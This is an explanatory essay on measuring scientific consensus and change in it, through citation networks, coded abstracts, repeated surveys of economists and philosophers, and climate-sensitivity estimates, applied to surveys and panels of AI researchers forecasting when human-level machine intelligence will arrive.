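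A low modularity score shows that researchers have stopped dividing into camps, but not what they agree on. When adams and Light (2015), in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, applied the method to 19,430 publications, they found high modularity until the mid-1980s, a steep fall over the next decade, and low scores ever since. To learn what the consensus was, they had to read the most-cited tenth of the papers from four of the time windows. The early papers had mixed findings, while the recent ones overwhelmingly found no difference between the children of same-sex couples and other children. When they restricted the network to papers closely connected to those cited in court briefs and a pediatricians' statement, the consensus seemed to arrive later. The choice of papers can therefore change the apparent date of consensus without changing the overall pattern.

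Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), in *Detecting Communities through Network Data*, object that some citations are hostile. They found that treating even a small proportion of citations as negative changes the detected communities significantly. If all citations are treated alike, they argue, the communities are specialized subfields rather than opposing sides. Shwed and Bearman replied that sorting friendly from hostile citations requires expert judgment, which their method was designed to avoid. Both points seem right, which limits what the method can do on its own.

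Other studies give reasons to side with the critics when a modularity score changes. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* tracked two HIV/AIDS journals from 1988 to 2008. Modularity rose overall, probably more because of specialization than growing conflict, but fell sharply after the journals began labeling articles by discipline. The score also depends on the algorithm. In the lecture slides, four algorithms give scores from 0.37 to 0.47 for the same network of characters in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, linked by who speaks after whom.

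To measure consensus on AI timelines from citations, an analyst would first need a stable literature, but much of the argument takes place in reports, blog posts and interviews that citation databases mostly leave out. The analyst would also have to separate critical citations from supportive ones, because a well-known forecast attracts both. Even then, little division in the citation pattern wouldn't show agreement on dates, because two researchers can cite the same work on computing power and predict AGI forty years apart.

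### Reading the papers

The most direct alternative is to read what scientists write and count the positions they take. Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013) did this for 11,944 abstracts published between 1991 and 2011 in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*. Two volunteers separately rated each abstract on a scale from explicit endorsement of human-caused warming to explicit rejection. If their ratings differed, they compared them, and a third person settled any remaining disagreements.

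| Position in the abstract | Share of all abstracts |
|---|---|
| Endorsed human-caused warming | 32.6% |
| Rejected it | 0.7% |
| Uncertain about the cause | 0.3% |
| Took no position | 66.4% |

Cook and colleagues calculated that 97.1% of the abstracts that took a position, about a third of the total, endorsed human-caused warming. This is the source of the often-repeated claim that 97% of climate papers agree, which usually omits the words "that took a position". Critics argue that the calculation excludes two-thirds of the evidence. If the abstracts that took no position are included, 32.6% endorsed human-caused warming.

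Neither denominator is right for every purpose. An abstract about rainfall in Peru has no reason to say what causes global warming, just as a genetics paper has no reason to say that DNA carries inherited information. Cook and colleagues also asked authors to rate their own full papers. The authors classed fewer of them as neutral than the raters who had read only the abstracts, and 97.2% of the papers that did take a position endorsed the consensus. This is good evidence that an abstract that took no position didn't usually indicate doubt, although the authors who responded may have differed from those who didn't.

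The economist Richard Tol made a different complaint in *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016), that Cook and colleagues had not tested for systematic differences between raters, had left many abstracts unaccounted for, and had not explained how they kept the ratings independent. He still saw very little reason to doubt the consensus itself. The historian Naomi Oreskes had found no papers rejecting the consensus in an earlier sample of 928, but Scientific American's *How to Determine the Scientific Consensus on Global Warming* says 75% of them supported human-caused warming. Her study and Cook's differ mostly in how many papers took a position at all.

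Papers that take no position make changes in consensus hard to measure, because scientists stop stating what nobody disputes. Suppose that 60 of 100 papers endorse a claim, 10 reject it and 30 take no position. Ten years later, 30 of 100 endorse it, 1 rejects it and 69 take no position. Support has risen from 86% to 97% among papers that take a position, but fallen from 60% to 30% among all papers.

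Most technical papers on AI don't discuss when AGI will arrive. Their authors may agree with their colleagues, have no opinion, or think a date would look unserious. To find out which, coders would have to ask them, as Cook and colleagues did. Coders would also need narrower categories than "endorses" and "rejects", since two papers that both describe AGI as "plausible within decades" could use different definitions and imply very different probabilities.

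### Asking the same questions again

Economists have questioned members of the American Economic Association about roughly the same propositions since 1976. Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez (2021), in *Consensus among economists 2020*, compare four of these surveys, from 1990 to 2020. Respondents could agree with a proposition, agree with a proviso, or disagree. The main measure of consensus is relative entropy, which is lowest when everyone gives the same answer:

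ε = − Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ 3

Here pᵢ is the share of people who chose answer i. The index is 0 if everyone chooses one answer and 1 if each answer gets a third. A split of 70%, 15% and 15% scores 0.75, and one of 65%, 20% and 15% scores 0.81. The cutoff for consensus is 0.80, so only the first split counts as consensus.

"Strong" consensus also requires that at least 67% of respondents agree, counting both kinds of agreement, or that at least 67% disagree, and that the answers differ from an even three-way split by more than chance would explain. Of the 22 propositions common to all four surveys, only 2 met this standard in 1990, and 7 did in 2020.

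That sounds like a profession coming together, but the cutoffs exaggerate it. *Alternative consensus measures*, an online appendix to the survey research, calls them "somewhat arbitrary" and turns to averages as a check. The average entropy of the 22 propositions fell from about 0.92 to 0.85, a real but modest change. Individual propositions also followed very different paths:

| Proposition | 1990 | 2000 | 2011 | 2020 |
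|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariffs and import quotas usually reduce economic welfare | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Fiscal policy significantly stimulates an economy with idle workers | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| A large trade deficit harms the economy | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| A minimum wage increases unemployment among young and unskilled workers | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

An observer in 2011 would have seen two decades of growing disagreement among economists about fiscal policy, but the trend reversed soon afterward. Economists also moved closer together on the trade deficit, though the majority switched sides. In 1990, 67% agreed at least partly with a statement about it, and in 2020, 65% disagreed. A clear majority view on the minimum wage disappeared. So consensus on one question can weaken even while the discipline converges on average.

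Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez suspect that new research explains the largest shifts, but they didn't test this. Changes in who answered could also have contributed. The 2020 survey was sent online to about 8,100 members, while earlier ones were sent by mail. Of the 2020 respondents who gave their politics, 47% were liberal or very liberal and 11% were conservative or very conservative. The earlier surveys didn't report respondents' politics, which could affect answers to propositions such as "The distribution of income in the U.S. should be more equal", which is partly a value judgment.

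The entropy index also ignores the order of the answers, which would be a serious flaw for AI forecasts. If 48% of economists agreed with a proposition, 48% disagreed and 4% agreed with a proviso, the index would be 0.76, within the limit for consensus. This split would count as "substantial consensus" on the survey's combined scale, because it also passes the test against chance. Forecast dates sorted into bins would have the same problem, since the index would be identical whether two equal camps expected AGI in 2030 and 2035 or in 2030 and 2100.

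Philosophers have taken more care to compare similar groups over time. The first PhilPapers Survey, in 2009, covered 931 philosophers at 99 departments. The second, in 2020, invited 7,685 people from many more departments, and 1,785 completed it. Comparing all the respondents would mix changes of opinion with the effect of adding new groups of philosophers. To measure change, the organizers therefore used only the 648 respondents from 100 departments that met similar criteria to the original ones.

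The answer form also changed between the 2009 and 2020 surveys of philosophers, making it easier in 2020 to accept several views at once. That year 30.6% of philosophers favored consequentialism, the theory that the rightness of an act depends on its results, but only 21.4% favored it alone. An analyst who counted one way for 2009 and the other way for 2020 could mistake this nine-point difference for a change in opinion.

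Even when two surveys cover similar departments, retirements and new hires can shift the results without anyone changing their mind. An analyst can remove this effect only by comparing the answers of people who took both surveys. This matching is even more important in surveys of AI researchers, because their field has grown much faster than philosophy.

### Following one estimate through time

When scientists are trying to measure a single number, their published estimates show how closely they agree. One example is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In 1979 a committee of the American National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has assessed it repeatedly since.

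| Year | Range | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | None |
| 1990 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | None |
| 2007 | 2 to 4.5 °C | At least 66% |
| 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | At least 66% |
| 2021 | 2.5 to 4 °C | At least 66% |

The estimated range for climate sensitivity barely changed for more than three decades, even though the science behind it changed a great deal. Charney's committee relied mainly on two groups' climate models in 1979, while later assessments drew on many more models, measured warming and ancient climates. The range's meaning also changed, because 1.5 to 4.5 degrees had no probability attached in 1979 but had one by 2013. In 1998 Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues argued that the range had become an anchor, which scientists kept partly because a stable number helped them deal with policymakers. A range can therefore stay the same while knowledge improves, and its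 stability doesn't prove that every new study independently reached the same answer.

The narrowing in 2021 came from combining several kinds of evidence. In an influential assessment the year before, Steven Sherwood and colleagues had brought together the physics of clouds and other feedbacks, warming since the nineteenth century, and evidence from past ice ages and warm periods. Very low or very high values fit poorly with at least one of these. Meanwhile, estimates from the newest generation of climate models ranged more widely, from about 1.8 to 5.6 degrees, compared with about 2.1 to 4.7 for the previous generation. An observer who tracked only the models would have reported growing disagreement just as the overall assessment became more precise.

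Estimates can also agree closely and be wrong. In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff examined the history of physical constants and found that physicists had repeatedly reported uncertainties that were too small. In 1941, the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the available measurements of the speed of light and recommended 299,776 kilometers per second, give or take 4. Several experiments had produced similar values, and Birge believed the number had finally settled. The accepted value is now 299,792.458, so his estimate was off by about 16 kilometers per second, about four times the stated uncertainty.

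One possible explanation is that experimenters search hard for mistakes when a result is far from the accepted value and stop searching when it is close. The group can then converge on a wrong value even if each experiment is careful and honest. Forecasters who check their answers against a published median before submitting them could converge on a wrong answer in the same way.

To learn from such histories, AI forecasters would need to keep their old ranges and compare them with later ones. If most forecasters' current medians fall outside the middle-50% ranges they gave five years ago, those ranges were probably too narrow, even though nobody yet knows the right date. The direction of the revisions also matters. Someone who gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040, but already expects to say 50% next year, should say 50% now. A few revisions in the same direction prove little, because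 similar news can arrive several times in a row. A long series of them across many forecasters would suggest that the group had been slow to respond to evidence.

### When agreement is evidence

None of these methods can show whether the majority is right. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, gives a simple argument for trusting a majority, but it assumes that each person is more likely to be right than wrong and that their errors are independent. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 100 of them copy the first, the chance is still 60%. If their errors are independent but each person has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time.

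Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, considers what else could explain an agreement. Scientists might agree for reasons unrelated to evidence, or happen to be right by luck, or all have been misled in the same way. If an observer can rule these out, the best remaining explanation is that the scientists know something. Miller proposes three conditions for reaching that conclusion:

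- Shared standards: the scientists mean the same things by their terms and have the same basic background assumptions.
- Independent lines of evidence: the conclusion appears to rest on several kinds of technique and method.
- Social diversity: the people who agree have different interests, employers, politics and backgrounds.

Miller illustrates the need for diversity with an imaginary consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. Population studies, animal experiments and laboratory work all support it, so the evidence looks independent. But if tobacco companies paid for all the studies, the conclusion still has a good chance of being false.

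The philosopher Jacob Stegenga agrees that a diverse group is more likely to consider all the evidence, but thinks rigorous methods for assessing it can achieve what is essential. On his view, too much diversity could even make it harder to hold people to a common standard. Miriam Solomon doubts that agreement needs any single explanation. Many scientists may each be drawn to the same theory by their own mix of ambition, ideology and training, and together produce a consensus that none of their evidence justified. Miller makes a similar point against another philosopher's account, arguing that leaders of the world's orthodox religions disagree about basic doctrine yet all reject homosexuality, and that this agreement is no evidence that they are right.

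Miller's conditions are hard to meet for AI. Company executives and safety researchers could agree on early dates while using different definitions of AGI. Forecasts based on benchmark scores, computing power and expert surveys are less independent than they look if the surveyed experts got their dates from the same benchmark charts. Diversity is also hard to achieve, because the people closest to the technology tend to work for the companies that sell it.

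*Disparate foundations of scientists' policy positions on contentious biomedical research* (Edelmann, Moody and Light, 2017) examined what scientists' positions depend on when the evidence is missing or contradictory. It studied scientists who had publicly taken sides on whether to limit experiments that create potentially pandemic pathogens. Researchers who specialized in the fields that do such work were more likely to support it, and opponents' positions were more closely tied to those of their collaborators. Both groups included serious scientists, but an observer who polled only virologists, or only public health researchers, would have got a misleading picture of expert opinion.

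The philosopher Peter Vickers offers a simpler test in *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022). He counts a claim as settled for good if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would state it as fact without hedging, and their community is large, international and diverse. Nonspecialists could apply this test without judging the evidence themselves, and Vickers and colleagues have since shown that pollsters can ask scientists such questions quickly and on a large scale.

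The figure of 95% is partly a convention, and the result depends on who counts as relevant. The rule is also hard to test against history. If a critic points to a confident consensus that later collapsed, Vickers can answer that support probably fell short of 95%, or that the community was too narrow, and usually no poll exists to check this. The record of lone dissenters isn't strong evidence against consensus. In *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017), the blogger Scott Alexander checked the first ten names on a popular list of ridiculed scientists who were later vindicated, and was not very impressed by its claims.

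Vickers's test doesn't work for AI timelines, because it requires people to state a claim without hedging. A careful forecaster who gives AGI a 70% chance by 2040 is deliberately hedging, so forecasters would fail the test even if they all agreed on 70%.

### Claims that nobody can check yet

The main obstacle to using these methods for AI forecasts is that researchers designed them for claims about what is already true. Smoking caused cancer before anyone agreed that it did, and light traveled at the same speed in 1941 as it does now. Scientists who were wrong could discover their error by running another experiment. Most AI forecasts can't yet be checked this way, so experts can come to agree before any result could show that they are wrong.

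Weak feedback can also affect whom a field promotes. The economists Akerlof and Michaillat modeled promotion in scientific fields and concluded that false paradigms are most likely to take hold where tests of quality have low power, meaning that they often fail to reject bad work. Long-range forecasting fits that description unusually well, since a forecaster can build an entire career before the forecast date arrives. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) uses a network model to show that pressure to fit in can also damage a scientific community's beliefs, though it notes that copying others is often sensible because they may know something.

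Climate sensitivity is a property of the climate system today, so scientists can estimate it from ancient climates and recent warming, even though nobody has watched the planet respond fully to doubled carbon dioxide. The date of AGI isn't fixed in the same way. It depends partly on decisions that investors and governments have yet to make, and forecasts may influence those decisions. Two experts could agree completely about the technology and still give different dates because they expect different laws.

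The methods are better suited to the present-day claims that forecasters use in their arguments. Researchers can already test whether high benchmark scores predict success at real work, how much AI tools speed up AI research, and whether more computing power still brings the expected gains. They could classify the papers on each question by their findings and ask the same people about it every year. If experts came to agree on the answers but their dates for AGI stayed decades apart, the disagreement would have to come from something else, such as how they define AGI or what they expect governments and companies to do.

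## Repeated surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers have been answering survey questions about human-level AI since at least 1972. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counted 19 surveys that asked for a date. Those before 2016, such as the 2012–2013 survey described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), were mostly small and differed in their definitions and in the kinds of expert they questioned. Most of the pooled forecasts in the 19 surveys fell between 2035 and 2050, but those made since 2016 fell mostly between 2040 and 2070. Because the questions and respondents also changed, nobody can say how much of this apparent shift to later dates was a change of opinion.

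The surveys that began in 2016 are easier to compare because their organizers kept most of the wording and repeatedly surveyed authors from the same conferences.

### Four surveys, 2016 to 2023

In May and June 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and several colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. They received 352 responses, a 21% response rate according to *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander's essay on how well the forecasts held up. Some respondents got the HLMI question and others the FAOL question. The pooled answers gave an even chance of HLMI by 2061 and of FAOL by 2138.

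In late 2019 Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences. They received 524 responses (20%), of which 296 contained usable forecasts. They also changed the milestone, defining "human-level machine intelligence" as the point when machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is an easier target than the original HLMI, which requires machines to do every task, and more cheaply. In the pooled forecast, the new milestone had a 50% chance of being reached by 2060.

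Grace's team used the original HLMI wording again in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). They contacted about 4,271 people, a random half of the 2021 conference authors, because another survey team was using the other half. Of those contacted, 738 (17%) responded. The team first published an HLMI date of 2059 and later revised it to 2060. The FAOL date was 2164.

The October 2023 survey expanded to six publication venues and offered everyone $50, after a pilot study showed that payment raised the response rate. It received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, or 15%. The HLMI date was now 2047 and the FAOL date 2116. The journal version of the paper appeared in October 2025, so the forecasts are two years older than its publication date suggests.

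| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| Late 2019 | 524 | 20% | 2060 (easier definition, different pooling method) | Not reported |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in little more than a year. The forecast date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 26 years later in the first period and 48 years earlier in the second.

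Papers also report other dates for the 2016 survey's forecasts. Zhang and colleagues put its HLMI date at 2058 because they pooled the same answers differently. Grace and colleagues give its FAOL date as 2138 in a table and 2136 in their text. Comparing 2058 from the 2016 survey with 2060 from the 2022 survey would suggest that timelines had lengthened, but the method Grace and colleagues used for both surveys shows them shortening by a year.

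### How three answers become one curve

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. One person might say that HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years, a 50% chance within 25 and a 90% chance within 50. The analysts then look for a smooth curve that passes close to all three points. They use the gamma distribution, which starts at zero, rises and levels off at 100%:

F(t) = [ 1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ) ] ∫ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx, for x from 0 to t

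F(t) is the probability that HLMI arrives within t years, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve approach 100%. The curve has two adjustable parameters, the shape k and the scale θ, and a computer picks the pair that minimizes the squared errors at the three points. For the person above, a shape of 2.5 and a scale of 11.5 years fits well. That curve reaches 10% after about 9 years, 50% after 25 and 90% after 53.

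Grace's team then averages everyone's curves:

F̄(t) = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ(t)

If three respondents give HLMI a 10%, 30% and 80% chance of arriving within 20 years, the pooled curve is at 40% in year 20. The headline date is the year the curve crosses 50%.

The average curve mixes disagreement with uncertainty, so three confident people who expect HLMI in 10, 20 and 60 years can produce the same curve as one very unsure person.

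Zhang and colleagues pooled the answers differently. They drew a single curve from the median of respondents' shape parameters and the median of their scale parameters. The result is something like a typical respondent's curve, so it leaves out most of the disagreement between people and rises more steeply. They published both versions for a set of nearer milestones. In 2019 the pooled date for AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller was about 2034 by either method. But the same answers gave a range from a 25% chance to a 75% chance of 2029 to 2042 with the median method and 2027 to 2067 with averaged curves, which is about three times as wide.

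The 10% date for HLMI in the 2016 survey also depends on how the answers are combined. It is 2025 with averaged curves and 2032 with the median method.

The gap between the two curves is only a rough sign of disagreement, because the median shape and median scale may come from different respondents, and the resulting curve may not match anyone's forecast. Gamma curves also can't represent a respondent who thinks HLMI may never arrive, because every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%.

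The choice of method can reverse the direction of a trend. Zhang and colleagues report that 13 of 18 milestone forecasts moved earlier between 2016 and 2019, using the median method. In their supplementary figures for averaged curves, only 7 moved earlier and 11 moved later.

### Did the answers move closer together?

The published results aren't enough to tell whether disagreement has narrowed. Neither Grace and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues give quartiles of individual HLMI dates for any survey year. Both papers plot a random selection of individual respondents' curves, which differ widely, but readers can't measure a change in spread from these plots.

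The pooled HLMI curves at least have two published points for 2016, 2022 and 2023, all from the averaging method.

| Survey | Years until a 10% chance | Years until a 50% chance | Gap in years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 9 | 45 | 36 | 5.0 |
| 2022 | 7 | 38 | 31 | 5.4 |
| 2023 | 4 | 24 | 20 | 6.0 |

Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the gap between the 10% and 50% dates for HLMI shrank by almost half, but the ratio of the time until the 50% date to the time until the 10% date rose slightly. For FAOL, the gap fell from 102 years to 79, while the ratio rose from 6.1 to 6.6. We would expect this pattern if researchers shortened their timelines without coming to agree. The ratios are sensitive to small changes in the 10% date because it is now so close. If it were half a year later, the 2023 ratio for HLMI would fall to 5.3. The ratios also describe the pooled curve, so they include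 each researcher's own uncertainty as well as disagreement between researchers.

For nearer milestones, Zhang and colleagues measured how far individual answers lay from the median answer to the same question. The average distance was about 14 years in 2016 and 80 years in 2019, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and a few very large answers can produce it. The average distance from the mean rose from 17 years to 141, and that difference was significant at the 5% level. The question had also changed, because respondents in 2016 estimated when a milestone would be feasible, while those in 2019 estimated when someone would achieve it and make it public, which also depends on whether anyone tries.

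Quartiles are more informative here, and the 2019 paper gives them for milestones. Fourteen people estimated how many years it would take for AI to have a 50% chance of composing a top-40 song. Their median answer was 5.5 years, the middle half of the answers ran from 3.5 to 20 years, and the longest was 100. This sample is too small to support a trend.

The researchers themselves didn't think they disagreed very much. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much their views on when HLMI would exist differed from the typical AI researcher's. Of these, 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount", and 10% "a lot". People can easily underestimate a disagreement they have never had reason to discuss.

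Anyone can now do the missing calculation, because Grace's team has put the anonymized answers online. About half of the respondents directly stated the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI, so no curve fitting is necessary. An analyst could find the quartiles of those answers for each survey and compare them in years and as ratios. The standard deviation would be a bad choice because of how the team handled "never". In the 2022 data, they replaced it with the longest time any other respondent gave, and in the 2023 data, with 100 million years.

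### How much the wording matters

The surveys contain two built-in experiments on wording, because the organizers assigned people to different versions of the questions at random.

The larger effect is the gap between HLMI and FAOL, which was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. The two questions differed in more than their definitions. Only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the FAOL question had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job first may well lead people to give a later date for all jobs.

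Grace and colleagues also estimated a date in a third way, by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. Extending that progress at a constant rate gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This isn't strong support for the HLMI date, because there is no rule for how many areas have to reach human level before machines can do everything.

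The second experiment varies the form of the answer. In the fixed-probabilities version, people say how many years it will take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. In the fixed-years version, they give the chance that HLMI exists in 10, 20 and 40 years. A person with settled views should give answers that fit the same curve either way. In 2023, the fixed-probabilities version put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the fixed-years version put it 34 years away.

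The same effect appeared in the 2019 survey. In a regression on the logarithm of the waiting time, the fixed-probabilities version had a coefficient of −0.57, which means timelines were about 43% shorter. Zhang and colleagues write 57%, apparently reading the coefficient as a percentage. They caution that none of their regression results would survive a correction for multiple comparisons, but the effect has appeared in every round.

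Curve fitting may be part of the explanation. Someone who gives HLMI a 20% chance within 40 years has not stated a 50% date, so that date comes from extending a fitted curve past the last year in the question. Small differences in low probabilities can then move the date by decades.

| Comparison | Difference in the even-chance date |
|---|---|
| HLMI, 2022 and 2023 surveys | 13 years |
| HLMI in 2023, fixed probabilities and fixed years | 17 years |
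| FAOL, 2022 and 2023 surveys | 48 years |
| HLMI and FAOL, 2023 | 69 years |

Both wording effects are larger than the widely reported change in the HLMI date. They make the level unreliable, so "2047" shouldn't carry much weight as a date, but the surveys can still detect a trend if the questions stay the same and about half of the respondents get each version every time. Grace and colleagues checked this by comparing 2022 and 2023 answers to the fixed-probabilities version alone. After they dropped the most extreme answers, the average time to an even chance of HLMI had fallen by 12.5 years (95% interval about 8 to 17), and the time for FAOL had fallen by 38 years (13 to 62). For HLMI, even the version that produced later dates in 2023 gave 34 years, below the combined 2022 figure of 37.

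Wording effects are a bigger problem for measuring disagreement. Suppose everyone held the same view of AI, but the half who got the fixed-probabilities version answered 17 years and the half who got the fixed-years version answered 34. Pooling the answers would give two clusters and a standard deviation of 8.5 years, even though no one disagreed. Analysts therefore have to calculate the spread separately for each version.

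Alexander suggests that wording matters so much because most respondents had no settled view and made one up on the spot. The 2023 survey supports this. Only 7.6% said they had previously thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive. Across the questions about future milestones, 206 people gave probabilities that fell as the deadline got later, which is inconsistent, since anything that happens within 10 years also happens within 20.

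Alexander also compared the milestone forecasts from 2016 and 2022. The forecast dates should have stayed the same if people had a date in mind and learned nothing new, and moved six years later if they were just choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable. The median milestone moved three years later. Some respondents seem to have missed recent developments. In 2022 the median forecast for AI to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker was 2027, although three judges agreed that a program had reached that standard in 2019.

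If many respondents improvise their answers, part of the measured disagreement is noise. That noise could shrink just because respondents had longer to think or had all picked up the same few dates.

### Changed minds or changed respondents

Two surveys can get different results because they sampled different people, even if nobody has changed their mind. The 2019 survey is unusually helpful here because Zhang and colleagues also recontacted all 352 respondents from 2016. They received 84 replies and could match 49 people's HLMI forecasts across the two surveys. These people saw the same HLMI wording both times.

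| | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Full 2016 sample, then the new 2019 sample | 2058 | 2060 |
| The 49 people who answered both times | 2062 | 2076 |

All four dates come from the median method. The dates from the two main samples hardly differ, but the people who answered twice gave a date 14 years later the second time.

The change between the main samples splits into two parts:

change between samples = change among repeat respondents + change in the gap between the full sample and the repeat respondents

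With the figures above:

2060 − 2058 = (2076 − 2062) + [ (2060 − 2076) − (2058 − 2062) ]

2 = 14 − 12

Changed minds moved the date 14 years later, and everything else moved it 12 years earlier. These two parts always add up to the total change, but the second reflects a change in who was surveyed only if nothing else differed between the groups. The new sample was also given an easier definition, which should have made its date earlier. The wording probably explains some of the 12 years, and with the original question the new sample might also have given a later date than the researchers of 2016.

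The repeat respondents weren't quite typical either. In 2016, their forecast date was already four years later than the full sample's. Of the 2016 respondents who replied again, 14% had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't. Researchers educated in Asia gave earlier dates in every survey Grace's team ran.

It is also uncertain whether the 49 changed their minds at all. The difference between their two pooled curves wasn't statistically significant, and the two versions of the question gave different results.

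| Median answer among repeat respondents | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance (27 people) | 47 | 40 |
| Chance within 10 years (22 people) | 2% | 1% |
| Chance within 20 years (same 22) | 10% | 4% |
| Chance within 40 years (same 22) | 22% | 10% |

The median date among respondents who gave years moved only slightly earlier, from 2063 to 2059. Those who gave probabilities became more skeptical, and their change was significant when Zhang and colleagues tested the two groups separately. The well-known shift from 2062 to 2076 therefore seems to be due largely to 22 people, most of whom put the chance of HLMI within 40 years so low that their 50% date had to come from the fitted curve.

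The mean does not represent the answers of the 27 people who gave a number of years. It fell from 453 years in 2016 to 125 in 2019 because of a few extreme answers, while the median fell only from 47 to 40.

The HLMI question stayed the same between 2022 and 2023, but the sample changed because the organizers added four publication venues and the field was growing. The new venues made almost no difference to the forecasts. In 2023, the HLMI dates of people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML differed by about three months from those of people who hadn't. For FAOL the difference was about six years, which is small next to the 48-year change between the two surveys.

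The regional mix can't explain the 13-year change in the HLMI date either. In 2023, respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Even if nobody in the 2022 sample and everybody in the 2023 sample had been educated in Asia, the date would have moved by only about 11 years. The real difference in regional mix must have been far smaller. Among HLMI respondents whose region was known, the share educated in Asia was 38% in 2019 and 39% in 2023. A rise of ten percentage points in that share would move the pooled date by roughly one year.

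That leaves a real difference in outlook between the researchers surveyed in mid-2022 and those surveyed in late 2023. ChatGPT launched between the two surveys and is an obvious possible cause. But the surveys can't show whether established researchers revised their views or were joined by newcomers who expected earlier dates. Only about 45 of the people who answered in 2022 had also answered in 2016. To help with this, AI Impacts contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and asked them their old questions again in 2022. The main paper doesn't report those answers, though they would be more useful for studying convergence than another few thousand new respondents. With them, an analyst could check whether the repeat respondents' forecasts had moved closer together, and whether those of the rest of the sample had too.

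### Surveys since 2024

In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Commentators often contrast this figure with the short timelines of company leaders.

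This result doesn't show when researchers expect AGI, however. A researcher could think that present methods will fall short and still expect a new method within five years, or think that present methods will get there, but only in 2050. Opinion about how AGI will come about was fairly one-sided, though about a quarter of respondents didn't share the majority view. Finding out whether that view is spreading or fading would require repeating the survey, but "current" in the 2025 question referred to the methods of 2025. If developers had added new techniques by the next survey, a researcher who changed their answer might have changed their mind about scaling or might simply be judging different technology.

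O'Donovan and colleagues ran their own, bigger survey in June and July 2024. They emailed almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers and analyzed 4,260 responses. Most of their questions concerned benefits, harms and regulation, because they object to using researchers as forecasters. They argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. This criticism is fair when the public sees only a single pooled date. It applies less to the questions, since three probabilities from each of 1,714 people contain a great deal of information about variety and uncertainty, although the published summaries leave most of it out.

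*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports newer timelines from 421 respondents to a survey that opened in November 2024. Epoch AI later found that respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later had forecast developments in 2025 about equally well. But the respondents were people interested in forecasting AI, so adding their dates to a series based on conference authors would create the kind of composition effect described above.

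## Panels that ask the same people again

The surveys of conference authors don't show whether established researchers changed their minds after 2022 or newcomers who forecast earlier dates joined them. In a panel, researchers can see how far each person's answer moved and in which direction. Zhang and colleagues could do this for only 49 people in 2019. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, follows several hundred.

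### How a panel can mislead

A panel keeps its advantage only while people keep answering. Suppose five people expect AGI in 5, 15, 20, 25 and 60 years, and the first and last then leave the panel. The standard deviation falls from 19 years to 4, though nobody has changed their mind. Analysts can avoid this by calculating both standard deviations from only the people who answered both times, but the result then describes only those people. If the people who left were changing their minds fastest, the panel will look steadier than expert opinion is.

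Karger and colleagues report that the number of experts completing the LEAP survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds and by 4% between the second and third. The second drop ranged from 1.7% among economists to 7.2% among policy specialists, so dropout can also change the mix of the panel. At most 399 experts and superforecasters completed the first round, so the 264 who completed both the first and eighth rounds are at least 66% of that group. The institute's summary of the eighth round doesn't compare the first-round answers of those who stayed and those who left.

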